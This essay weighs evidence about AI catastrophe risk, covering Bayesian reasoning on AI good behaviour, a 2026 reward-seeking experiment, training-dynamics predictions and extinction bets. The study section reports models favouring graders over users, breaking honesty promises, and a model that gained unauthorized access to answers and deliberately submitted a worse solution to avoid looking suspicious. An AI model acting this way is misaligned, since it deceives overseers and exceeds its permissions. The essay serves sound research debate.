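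The distinction between alien and human motives also matters less than it seems, since a selfish human with overwhelming power would be dangerous too. One commenter made this point, and another correctly replied that it is a different argument from the book's and needs its own defense. Even if Mechanize's founders refuted the claim about alien motives, a good deal of danger would remain. They try to address this by noting that Yudkowsky and Soares favor making humans more intelligent. They argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. That is reasonable if the AIs are as decent as the people we would choose to enhance, but examples of AI blackmail, cheating and flattery can't establish that they are.

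Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the strange output that models produce when users give them prompts designed to break their training. Mechanize's founders think this has little relevance because they see no reason to expect a future superintelligence to operate on inputs chosen to confuse it. The same critic replied that Grok's outburst had required no such prompt, since an xAI employee had apparently just told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

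A reader who liked the essay suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares would hold the same view even if none of the six cases had happened. If so, the cases can't support their theory, because an observation is evidence for a theory only if its absence would have been evidence against it.

### What good behavior can show

The main evidence Mechanize's founders offer is that AIs behave well. Millions of people use them every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated this argument and answered that companies trained their chatbots until they sounded friendly, so their friendly tone is weak evidence about their internal state. Many different goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role, and they think most of those goals would be fatal for us if a powerful AI pursued them hard.

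Mechanize's founders object that we could dismiss anyone's behavior this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be trying to poison everyone, but we rightly find poisoning implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

We find it implausible that a coworker who brings in cookies is a poisoner because we know from experience that very few coworkers are. The probability is tiny before anyone sees the cookies. Nobody has comparable experience with AIs more capable than people, and the probability that such an AI is misaligned, before considering its behavior, is part of what the two sides disagree about. A job interview is a closer comparison, because honest and dishonest applicants both have good reason to be pleasant.

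Suppose someone thinks an AI is equally likely to have good goals (the ones its developers intended) or bad ones. The probability that it behaves well in some test is 0.95 if its goals are good and 0.90 if they are bad. If the AI behaves well, the probability that its goals are good rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If an AI with bad goals had only a 0.30 probability of behaving well, the same good behavior would raise the probability of good goals to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), or 76%.

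| Probability that an AI with bad goals behaves well | Probability of good goals after good behavior | Probability of good goals after a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
| 0.60 | 61% | 11% |
| 0.30 | 76% | 7% |

Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore treat friendliness as weak evidence and misbehavior as stronger evidence without contradiction. In the top row, good behavior moves the probability by one percentage point and a lapse moves it by seventeen. But this holds only if AIs with good goals lapse less often than AIs with bad ones. If clumsy, well-meaning systems would lapse just as often, neither result is evidence about goals.

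Many friendly conversations help less than one might expect because they are not independent. If an AI with bad goals is polite to one user because training taught it to be polite to users, it will be polite to the next for the same reason. If the conversations were independent, twenty of them would raise the top row's 51% to about 75%, since (0.95 / 0.90)²⁰ is about 2.9.

The dispute over friendly chatbots is mostly about how often an AI with bad goals would behave well. Mechanize's founders need this to be rare, and they can argue that some of the bad motives would have shown themselves in so many varied situations. Yudkowsky and Soares, who need it to be common, can point to the training. A commenter sympathetic to them added that a plot would gain current models nothing, because none could survive without people or take over the world. More friendly conversations of the usual kind won't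 settle this, so researchers need situations in which an AI with bad goals would act differently from one with good goals.

The essay's argument about evolution is relevant to the starting odds instead. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network, directly adjusts all the network's internal numbers. Mechanize's founders think this makes the result much more predictable. They compare it to a good upbringing, since a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly come to condemn it too.

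Critics replied that developers can adjust every number in the network without knowing what to adjust it to. Developers choose a fairly simple measure of success and a simple rule for updating the network, and both would easily fit into a genome. Another objection was that many different goals are compatible with the same training data, however finely training adjusts the network. These are good reasons to doubt that developers get exactly the goals they want, but they are far from enough to establish the book's claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours.

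### The first attempt that matters

Yudkowsky and Soares have a further reason to discount the good behavior of existing systems. Engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, but those ideas must also work on AIs strong enough to do it. They call this the gap between "before" and "after". If a method fails after the gap, nobody will be left to correct it, so it has to work on the first attempt.

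Mechanize's founders don't believe in such a sharp line. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world either. They also imagine a program to make people smarter over many generations. The last generation might easily defeat everyone else, but the generations before it would give people plenty of chances to notice and correct problems. They say AI developers have already worked this way. Between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI made its models far more obedient by releasing them, finding faults and fixing them, without any single breakthrough in alignment.

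Yudkowsky and Soares answer people who expect slow progress by comparing it to enslaving young dragons, which will roast their masters once fully grown, however long that takes. Mechanize's founders object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. The objection is fair, because the comparison assumes what Yudkowsky and Soares need to show. A LessWrong commenter made the point better without the analogy, arguing that developers will eventually have an AI that could disempower humanity, whatever came before it, and that current models still misbehave in ways nobody expected even though they are easier to align.

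Gradual progress gives developers more tests, but a test helps them only if an AI with bad goals might fail it, so the figure in the table matters here too. If such an AI can tell at every stage that it is still too weak to win, it will behave well at every stage, and passing ten tests will be little more evidence of safety than passing one. If such AIs often misjudge their own strength, some should resist too early and get caught. Someone who expects iteration to work could therefore predict how many serious but failed attempts people should see before any AI could succeed, and someone who expects patient deception could predict fewer, though the essay gives no such estimate.

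### Arguments that survive refutation

1a3orn, who scored Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, made a related complaint in *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom*. Gyges puts the essay first in a reading list against belief in inevitable doom. He takes from it that people believe in doom more because it is a compelling meme than because of any particular argument, and that having many arguments is no merit in itself.

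Someone who stays just as confident after losing an argument invites suspicion but is sometimes right to do so. Suppose a pessimist sees five independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a 40% chance. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If a critic completely refutes one, the total falls only to 87%. If the critic refutes three, it should fall to 64%, and a pessimist who still says 92% has miscalculated. The arguments for the five may instead share a premise, for example that training leaves AIs with bad goals, and evidence against that premise would then weaken them all.

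Gyges tried to avoid this fault in his own arguments. He chose ones that overlap as little as possible, and says that if any of them proved wrong, the case for doom would be considerably stronger. He thinks the weakest is that AI uses too much energy to improve itself rapidly. More efficient algorithms or computers could remove that limit, and he would then worry more. Readers can check for such efficiency gains without waiting for a catastrophe.

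A critic of MIRI on LessWrong demanded testable predictions from the pessimists. To the critic, MIRI's staff seemed to put the chance of doom above 99% because of deep insight into the nature of intelligence, but they made no unusual predictions about intelligence that could be checked before doom. The critic considered this an immense red flag. The critic argued that if someone prophesied death by asteroid, we would ask where in the sky to look for it before we moved into underground bunkers, and that people who hadn't insisted on such predictions in the past would have fallen for straightforward cults.

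A defender of the pessimists answered with a cartoon of a dog in a burning room. People who warn the dog can correctly predict that the room will get hotter and brighter. This tests them against anyone who expected the fire to go out, but not against someone who also expects it to grow and thinks the dog will somehow survive. Similarly, pessimists predicted that AGI was possible within our lifetimes and would be a unified agent instead of a tool or a set of modules. Those predictions tested them against most people, who disagreed, but not against the few optimists who expected the same kind of AI and a good outcome.

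The defender concluded that "Falsifiability is symmetric". If pessimists and optimists expect the same observations, neither group has passed a test that the other failed. This is right, because the likelihood ratio is then 1. If Yudkowsky and Soares always expected friendly chatbots, the chatbots refute neither them nor Mechanize's founders.

The symmetry leaves everyone with the odds they started with, which need not be even. To move from even odds to 99%, a person needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99, or more than six bits, and predictions that both sides share supply none of it. The defender correctly pointed out that people can also examine the assumptions behind a theory and compare how simple the theories are. Bensinger's view that an outcome may be easier to predict than the path to it relies on this kind of reasoning. But someone who gets above 99% this way has to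 trust that reasoning a great deal.

Very confident optimists have the same problem. In the discussion of Mechanize's essay, one skeptic endorsed a chance of less than 0.001% that a single human or AI agent will hold more power than everyone else combined within ten years, but called the number "just a guess". Another participant in the LessWrong exchange argued that people who want to stop AI don't need a figure like 90%, because most claim only that the risk is at least 5% or that nobody knows. The participant thought the burden of proof was on anyone who denies both claims. Because the evidence favors neither side, it supports such modest claims over extreme ones, but whether a 5% risk justifies stopping depends on what would be lost by stopping.

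### An experiment on motives

Some researchers have begun to create situations in which good and bad motives lead to different behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety laboratory Apollo Research, does this for one motive that can arise in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an AI attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The AI may learn to do what its developers want. It may also learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that, which the paper calls reward-seeking.

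Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a boat-racing program that kept spinning around because this scored well. The program had no concept of a grader, so it was hacking its reward without seeking it. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might see that it could cheat on a programming task but do the task honestly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch it. Watching such a model at work can't reveal its motive, because a well-motivated model would also do the task honestly.

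Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by changing what the model believed about its grader. They wrote descriptions of fictional worlds, had a language model expand each into about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, internal memos and academic papers, and trained the model under study on them. In one world, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. A second copy of the model learned the opposite. If each copy writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader and not the users.

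The measure is the gap R(grader likes *f*, users dislike *f*) − R(grader dislikes *f*, users like *f*), where R is the share of the model's programs that have some feature *f*. A positive gap means the grader has more influence than the users. The researchers usually express the gap in log-odds so that they can compare common features with rare ones.

The researchers had to give the grader and the users opposite tastes, because a model that learned only the grader's taste might assume that users share it and follow it to please them. They also had to avoid stating the grader's taste directly in the prompt, because models can recognize such a statement as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, but it shows how a model can pass a test of its motives while having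 the wrong motive.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. They then applied it to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly favored the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership during the run, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The balance between the other parties changed little.

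One test forced the model to choose between finishing a task and keeping an explicit promise to be honest. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A late snapshot broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. Learning that the grader rewards finished tasks rather than honesty roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early snapshot and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late one. Part of the difference between the snapshots may come from the documents, which discuss honesty at length and seem to have made the early snapshot more honest in both conditions.

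Anyone who saw only the late snapshot that expected a reward for honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. In this test, a model with a motive its developers did not intend behaved well about as often as in the top row of the table. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that good behavior is weak evidence of a model's motives. Mechanize's founders had written that there was no specific evidence that AIs hide unwanted motives behind good behavior. There is now some evidence that good behavior can depend on what a model expects its grader to reward.

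Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. It then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

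The same findings fit the book's theory of alien drives poorly, because a reward-seeking model has much the same motive as a student who studies only what will be on the exam. The motive was also possible to predict, since Cotra had described it in 2022 and Carlsmith in 2023. Mechanize's founders could claim that the result supports their own view. They had named reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, and they insist that "You do get what you train for", which is true of o3 if OpenAI trained it for a high score. Neither they nor Yudkowsky and Soares gave the result a probability in advance, so neither side has earned credit for it.

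Two limits matter for the catastrophe claim. The snapshots had no safety training, so they are not the o3 that the public used. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal until nobody is watching. Only the second kind is waiting to act on a different goal, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

### Predictions about training

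Pessimists cannot take much credit for foreseeing that AIs would exploit flaws in their rewards, because engineers already knew this could happen. A commenter under Mechanize's essay cited a 1998 paper in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle toward a target. Its designers rewarded it for heading toward the target but did not penalize it for heading away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. A theory of misalignment earns credit if it specifies the conditions under which a motive will appear, preferably before anyone has looked for that motive.

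Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase in future models because companies are doing far more reinforcement learning and because models increasingly understand their own situation. *Physics of RL*, a post that studies the question with a simple mathematical model, offers the more specific hypothesis that reward-seeking becomes more likely as the training tasks become more diverse.

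A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts, and each kind of task has its own trick that earns a high score. The model uses the right trick in half of its attempts. In another 1%, it uses a general strategy that also succeeds, which is to work out what the grader wants. With 10 kinds of task, each trick is reinforced about 500 times and the general strategy about 100 times, so the model comes to rely on the tricks. With 1,000 kinds of task, each trick is reinforced only about 5 times, but the general strategy is still reinforced about 100 times because it works on every task.

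In this version, the general strategy wins when there are more than 50 kinds of task. If the model tried it a tenth as often at the start, it would need ten times as many kinds of task to win. The boundary between the two outcomes is therefore a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. *Physics of RL* also finds a nearly straight boundary. Even if a model is very unlikely to think about its grader at first, a large enough variety of tasks can make that habit dominant by the end of training.

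Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general treatment, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, on 3 December 2026. It introduces "trait selection decomposition", a formal way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Its contributors also include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, another safety organization. They tested the framework on several real training pipelines and hope such measurements will give people a shared basis for comparing and testing qualitative arguments about why traits spread. The paper predicts that if developers use the same amount of computing power but more varied tasks, training will favor strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

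People can test this now by training two copies of a model with the same computing power, one on a few kinds of task and the other on many, and then using the method of Højmark and colleagues on both. If the copy trained on many kinds of task is no more reward-seeking than the other, the prediction has failed for that model.

There is already some evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. A single student project on a different model is not strong evidence against the trend in o3. But people who expect reward-seeking should now say how much training it takes to produce it, and how varied that training must be.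 If they merely decide afterward that Olmo 3 had too little, the result will not have counted against their theory. Mechanize's founders accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining away friendly chatbots in the same way.

If the prediction about varied training holds up, it will support the claim that ordinary training gives AIs motives their developers did not intend, which is the part of the pessimists' case that Mechanize's founders found empty. It will provide much less evidence about whether those motives lead to anyone's death. If the prediction fails in several models, that will favor the founders' view that a model's training data makes its eventual behavior fairly predictable.

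Either result would be weaker evidence for or against the book's own theory. Yudkowsky and Soares predict a complicated mix of strange drives, so a model that didn't seek reward would not surprise them, and a model with a simple, predictable desire for approval should surprise them a little. They could make their theory testable by saying how surprised they would be. Suppose they gave a 30% chance that "please the grader" would correctly predict most of a reward-trained model's choices in unfamiliar situations, and their critics gave 70%. Either result would then favor the side that gave it 70% by log₂(0.7 / 0.3), or about 1.2 bits.

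## Bets on human extinction

Experiments on training can test only part of the catastrophe claim, so some skeptics have asked pessimists to bet on human extinction. A pessimist who won such a bet would be dead and unable to collect, so even someone sure of extinction would have no financial reason to bet on those terms.

Bryan Caplan's solution is to reverse the order of payment. The skeptic pays first, and the pessimist repays a larger sum on a set date if people are still around. If the world ends before then, the pessimist has had extra money to spend. Caplan has made two small bets of this kind. Vasco Grilo, a donor who ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar, has made a much larger one.

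### The terms

In January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless misaligned AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky wrote the detailed terms. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth. He also wins if someone in control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world, but not if somebody builds an AI and turns it loose. Neither man may argue that the world only seems to have survived, for example because an AI is deceiving everyone. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes over the debt if they inherited more than $200 from him.

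On 4 June 2024 Grilo published the terms of the larger bet in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Greg Colbourn, an investor, thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo guessed that the risk of human extinction was one in ten million a year. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organization of his choice, €20,000 adjusted for US inflation since April 2024. The payment is due in January 2028, and Grilo plans to send it to an animal charity.

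The third bet is between Caplan and Colbourn. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says he has paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. He announced the bet on his blog, *Bet On It*, on 21 April 2026.

All three bets are narrower than the claim of catastrophe, because they depend on whether people are alive. If an AI took permanent control of the Earth but kept some humans alive, the pessimists would have been right about catastrophe and would still owe the money. Yudkowsky accepted this even though he wrote into the terms that his real concern is how the universe's resources are used, and an AI could seize those without killing everyone.

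### When the bet pays

Suppose the skeptic pays $1 now, and the pessimist will repay $k after T years if humanity survives. A pessimist who puts the probability of extinction at p expects to repay with probability 1 − p. The repayment is also less of a burden than it looks, because money grows in the meantime. If it grows at a rate d each year after inflation, the pessimist could cover the debt by investing k / (1 + d)^T today. The bet pays if the dollar received is worth more than the expected cost of the repayment:

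1 > (1 − p) × k / (1 + d)^T, which means p > 1 − (1 + d)^T / k.

In all three bets, k is 2. Grilo set d at 5% because global stocks returned about 5% a year, adjusted for inflation, from 1900 to 2022. The 2017 bet runs for almost 13 years, and money growing at 5% a year multiplies by about 1.88 in that time. The break-even probability is therefore 1 − 1.88/2, or about 6%. Grilo counted 3.67 years for his own bet. Money multiplies by 1.20 in that time, so the break-even probability is 1 − 1.20/2, or about 40%.

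| Bet | Years until repayment | Break-even probability at 2% growth | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13.0 | 35% | 6% | Pays even at 0% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | 3.7 | 46% | 40% | 29% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | 3.7 | 46% | 40% | 29% |

The rate of return matters a great deal in a long bet. If Yudkowsky could earn 10% a year, his $100 would grow to about $344 by 2030, and he could repay Caplan and keep the rest. At that rate, even someone with no fear of AI would accept the bet.

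The skeptic expects a profit whenever his own probability of extinction is below the same threshold. Grilo calculated that he needed a 60% chance of full repayment, so he could tolerate a 40% chance of not being repaid. His guess of a one in ten million chance of extinction was far lower than the bet required. Someone who thought humanity had a 30% chance of dying out by the end of 2027 could have taken Grilo's side and still expected to make money, as long as they trusted Colbourn to pay.

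Colbourn put the chance that doom would prevent the repayment at about 50%, above the threshold. At 5% growth, €20,000 due in 3.67 years is worth about €16,700 today. Half of that is about €8,400, so by his own estimates his expected gain on the bet was roughly €1,600. Grilo described the bet as close to neutral but slightly unfavorable for him, but he did not discount the later payment.

Caplan says that Colbourn accepted the same terms as Yudkowsky. He adds that AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected, so pessimists should be even more confident now that he will lose. But the pessimist must now repay double the money in under four years instead of thirteen, which raises the probability of extinction needed to break even from 6% to 40%. To charge Colbourn the same annual rate as Yudkowsky, Caplan should have asked for about $305 instead of $500. A pessimist who sees a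 20% chance of extinction before 2030 could consistently have accepted a bet like the 2017 one and turned down the 2026 one. Caplan acknowledges that the new bet is a much better deal for him.

### An extinction bet as a loan

The economist Scott Sumner raised a more serious problem in the first comment under Caplan's 2017 announcement. He asked why the bet wasn't just a loan, since the end of the world would also excuse him from paying off his mortgage. An extinction bet attracts a pessimist because he has to repay the money only if the world survives, but that is true of every loan.

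A loan of $1 at a real interest rate r requires a repayment of (1 + r)^T if humanity survives, whereas the bet requires k. The pessimist expects to make either payment with probability 1 − p. Because this probability is the same for both, it cancels, and the pessimist should choose whichever has the smaller repayment, even if they are 99% sure of doom.

If the upfront payment in a bet must be repaid k times over after T years, the implied annual interest rate is k^(1/T) − 1. For the 2017 bet, this is about 5.5% above inflation. Caplan made the same calculation and called the bet "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday. The implied rate for Grilo's bet is about 21%. For the 2026 bet, it is 2^(1/3.7) − 1, also about 21%, if we count from the day Caplan announced the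 payment.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Grilo's announcement, said Colbourn had made a bad bet because borrowing would have cost him less. Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 after four years, which is roughly 11% annual interest before subtracting inflation. Stein-Perlman thought the terms of such a bet should be compared with those of four-year personal loans. In other comments, several people offered to take Grilo's side, one of them for a six-figure sum, so Colbourn might have used the competition to negotiate a smaller repayment.

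Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, even though he owned property and other investments. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15% over five years, and he might lose the collateral if the lending service failed. Even 15% is well below what Grilo's bet costs him, so his trouble borrowing explains only part of his decision.

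Grilo had a good reply to the general objection. If a bet is better than nothing and a loan is better than the bet, the pessimist should keep taking loans until the next one costs as much as the bet, and then accept the bet too. So someone who turns down an extinction bet because loans are cheaper should have many loans. Because of the loan objection, skeptics can't learn much about a pessimist's sincerity from a refusal to bet alone. To test it, they have to look at how much the pessimist borrows and spends.

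### Default and collateral

The skeptic in an extinction bet is an unsecured lender for years and risks not being repaid. One reader of Caplan's 2017 announcement thought the most important question was whether both men, or their estates, would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it. Another suspected that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower depended partly on how strongly he believed in AI doom. Someone who expects the world to end has less reason to save or to protect a reputation for paying debts.

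A commenter named Sasha made the same point to Colbourn, arguing that if someone thinks the world will probably end within four years and that money might help to prevent it, it seems crazy not to spend everything and deal with the embarrassment in the unlikely event of survival. Sasha was wary of such bets because it seemed irrational for anyone to accept them in good faith. Colbourn replied that he would keep his word even if he were more than 90% sure of doom, because people "burning the commons for short term gain" had created the danger. Grilo expected the world to look about as risky in 2027 as in 2024, so he didn't think Colbourn would become desperate enough to break the agreement. He assumed he would get about 90% of the possible benefit.

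The chance of default also makes it harder to infer anything from a pessimist's acceptance. Suppose a person intends to repay with probability c if humanity survives. The break-even probability becomes 1 − (1 + d)^T / (ck). With Grilo's terms and a c of 50%, this is below zero, so even a careless borrower who thinks AI is perfectly harmless would expect to profit and would accept the bet, as a sincere pessimist would.

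Collateral would protect the skeptic, but it would remove most of a pessimist's reason to bet. Suppose Colbourn had locked €20,000 in an account as security for Grilo's €10,000. PauseAI would have €10,000 now, and Colbourn would lose the €20,000 if humanity survived. If he had instead given PauseAI €10,000 of that money directly, PauseAI would have the same amount, and he would still have €10,000 in 2028 if everyone lived. Yudkowsky apparently made a similar argument in the discussion of Grilo's bet, and another participant told Colbourn that he would do better to donate the money than to lock up twice as much and never get it back.

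Colbourn said that he planned to hold about half of his wealth for the long term anyway, since he gave humanity about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years. That is a sensible split given his beliefs, but it doesn't answer the objection, because he could instead spend half of whatever money he is willing to pledge. Pledging it makes sense only if he can't easily sell the asset or expects it to more than double by the time he must repay.

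A house comes closest to meeting the first condition, because the owner can keep using it or renting it out while it secures a debt. One volunteer wanted to bet Colbourn up to $10,000 if Colbourn secured the bet with something like a building. Colbourn had a rental house, but he had heard that such a contract would probably be unenforceable. He also considered an escrow account, which ties up the money and requires a third party whom both sides trust, and an automatic contract on a blockchain, which would need far more collateral than the debt in case the price of the cryptocurrency fell. He preferred to rely on his reputation, which he said he valued more than the sums at stake, though he recognized that strangers had no reason to take his word for it.

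### Why Colbourn bet anyway

Colbourn accepted such expensive terms because he wanted to show how seriously he took the danger. He wrote that signalling was his "major motivation", and he thought the bet would be a success if it led even one more person to take the danger as seriously. For about a year he had been offering similar bets on X, for as much as $250,000. He had hoped to find an opponent who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible and dismissed the risk. A bet against someone like Grilo, who had until recently donated mainly to AI safety, was a weaker signal.

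Colbourn also wanted PauseAI to have the money soon, because he thought a given sum in 2024 would do far more to prevent doom than twice as much in 2028. His reasoning depends both on how likely he thinks doom is and on what he thinks PauseAI can achieve. Someone who was sure of doom and thought nothing could prevent it would have no reason to seek the donation.

Colbourn's third reason was that he expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double over the 3.67 years of the bet if the world survived. That implies a return of at least 21% a year. At that rate the break-even probability of extinction is zero, so his confidence in his investments would have been enough to justify the bet even if he had no fear of AI. A critic in the same discussion had warned that people who accept extinction bets may be betting on high returns instead.

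Colbourn's acceptance of the bet is limited evidence of how likely he thought extinction was, because an activist might easily spend as much on a campaign as he stood to lose. Someone who gave extinction no chance and expected ordinary returns would lose about €6,700 by accepting, because PauseAI receives €10,000 and the repayment is worth €16,700 today. Either Colbourn's probability of extinction was above 40%, or the publicity, the earlier donation and his hopes for his investments were together worth at least part of that €6,700 to him.

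Some readers disliked the mixing of sincere belief with publicity or signalling. One thought it slightly bad for people to present a losing bet as a statement of belief when they hope to recover the loss in publicity. This reader cited a worse case, in which the investor Balaji Srinivasan bet that bitcoin would reach a million dollars within 90 days and had to concede. Another reader agreed that using bets for signalling makes them less useful for finding out what people believe. Colbourn denied that his bet was a losing one, citing his 50% chance of never having to repay and his expected investment returns.

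The complaint is reasonable, but Colbourn had also stated his probability publicly, which is more informative than the bet. If he gave a 50% chance of extinction by January 2028 and Grilo gave almost none, humanity's survival past that date will be one bit of evidence in Grilo's favor, and it would be the same if they had never exchanged any money.

### A joke about winning and losing

We can infer even less from Yudkowsky's acceptance. In a comment under Caplan's announcement, he explained that he had made and lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one against AlphaGo winning its match with Lee Sedol and the other against Donald Trump winning the presidency. He had sided with the superforecasters both times. Caplan had never lost a public bet. Yudkowsky therefore proposed "to exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning ability and my amazing bet-losing ability" by betting on the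 destruction of the world, so that if the pattern held, everyone would survive at least until 2030.

Yudkowsky emphasized that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance" on his part. He allowed that readers might infer something from the date, because when he jokingly imagined what to ask of Caplan's gift for winning bets, survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably request. This suggests that in 2017 he thought the danger might become acute around then, but it doesn't show how probable he considered that.

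Some readers took the joke more seriously. One guessed that Yudkowsky saw a tiny chance that Caplan's betting record really did influence events, which would make the bet a cheap way to reduce the risk of extinction. Another replied that Yudkowsky could hardly assign much probability to that. Either way, it is hard to infer Yudkowsky's beliefs from a bet he would be delighted to lose. If Caplan collects his $200 in 2030, he will have won the bet without refuting a forecast that Yudkowsky seriously made.

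The lost AlphaGo bet is better evidence of Yudkowsky's skill as a forecaster. He had a clear opinion about an imminent event in AI, staked thousands of dollars on it and was wrong. The result also counts against the superforecasters, who gave AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning, and it is not surprising for one event with that probability to happen. But the loss weakens Yudkowsky's use of AlphaGo as an example against Christiano, because AlphaGo's win surprised Yudkowsky too.

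### Whether sincere pessimists would borrow

Caplan ended his 2026 announcement by accusing pessimists of insincerity. He had never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years, he wrote, yet those who took their own view seriously "obviously would so borrow". Given the loan objection, borrowing is a better test of sincerity than the bets are, but how much a sincere pessimist should borrow depends heavily on the probability and date they assign to extinction.

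Suppose someone will earn $300,000 in the five years before a possible doomsday and another $300,000 in the five years after it. Suppose also that they can borrow without interest and that each doubling of their spending helps them equally, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 a year helps as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000. If p is the probability of doomsday, their best plan is to spend $600,000 / (2 − p) before the date and keep the rest for afterward.

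| Probability of doom on the date | Best spending before it | Amount borrowed | Left for the five years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $316,000 | $16,000 | $284,000 |
| 50% | $400,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 90% | $545,000 | $245,000 | $55,000 |
| 99% | $594,000 | $294,000 | $6,000 |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should borrow about enough for a car, or less after accounting for interest. Someone with savings could save a little less instead. Caplan's friends would not notice either change. At 90% or more, the change becomes drastic, and Caplan is right that we should be able to see it.

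The expected date of extinction matters at least as much as its probability. Suppose someone is certain that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2050, but considers each year from 2027 onward equally likely. They would then see only a 25% chance of humanity dying before a loan due at the start of 2033 had to be repaid. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, made this argument in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023). He described Yudkowsky's position as the view that AGI could come very soon, seems inevitable by 2050 unless civilization collapses, and would almost certainly kill us all. Mowshowitz thought that even this view didn't justify much debt, because someone who held it would still have a good chance of being alive when the loan was due, and might have to repay the money just before it could do the most good.

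He also asked what borrowers intend to do if the world hasn't ended by 2033. If they intend to repay, they must start preparing now, which leaves them little extra to spend. This is the collateral problem again, and it applies most clearly to people who would have to repay out of savings. People with steady jobs can repay from later wages, so they can move some spending forward. Mowshowitz's advice allows for this, since he tells his readers to avoid large debts other than a mortgage and recommends long, fixed-rate loans when they are available. He also observes that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month but not for years, so even a convinced pessimist gets less from the extra money than a simple calculation suggests.

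*You can't really bet on doom*, a post on LessWrong, adds a social reason for pessimists not to borrow heavily or spend their savings. It imagines a policymaker who asks a pessimist about his retirement savings and backs away on hearing that he has spent them on last pleasures and a bunker full of tinned food. People who want to persuade governments have to look respectable, and heavy borrowing would make them less convincing to nearly everyone except Caplan. A commenter gave another reason to save, arguing that even if the universe had a 95% chance of vanishing overnight, you should plan for the other 5%, because your plans matter only in that case.

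This last argument is too strong because it would justify normal retirement savings at any probability of doom, even though saving leaves people with less to spend while they are still alive. In the table above, the person who puts doom at 90% still keeps some money for the years after the date, but far less than before.

Some pessimists have changed their finances because they expect a catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo has said that his family left its student loans unpaid for this reason, and that he bought a car on the longest financing he could get when he could have paid cash. Someone in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum reported taking a six-figure pay cut in 2022 to work on reducing the risk, and also spending more. Colbourn had loans secured on cryptocurrency and was seeking bets of up to $250,000. Caplan's test looks for massive borrowing for pleasure, which none of these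 people reported, but it leaves out people who would rather use their money to prevent the catastrophe. Borrowing is also limited because few lenders will advance a large sum without security or a good income, as Colbourn found.

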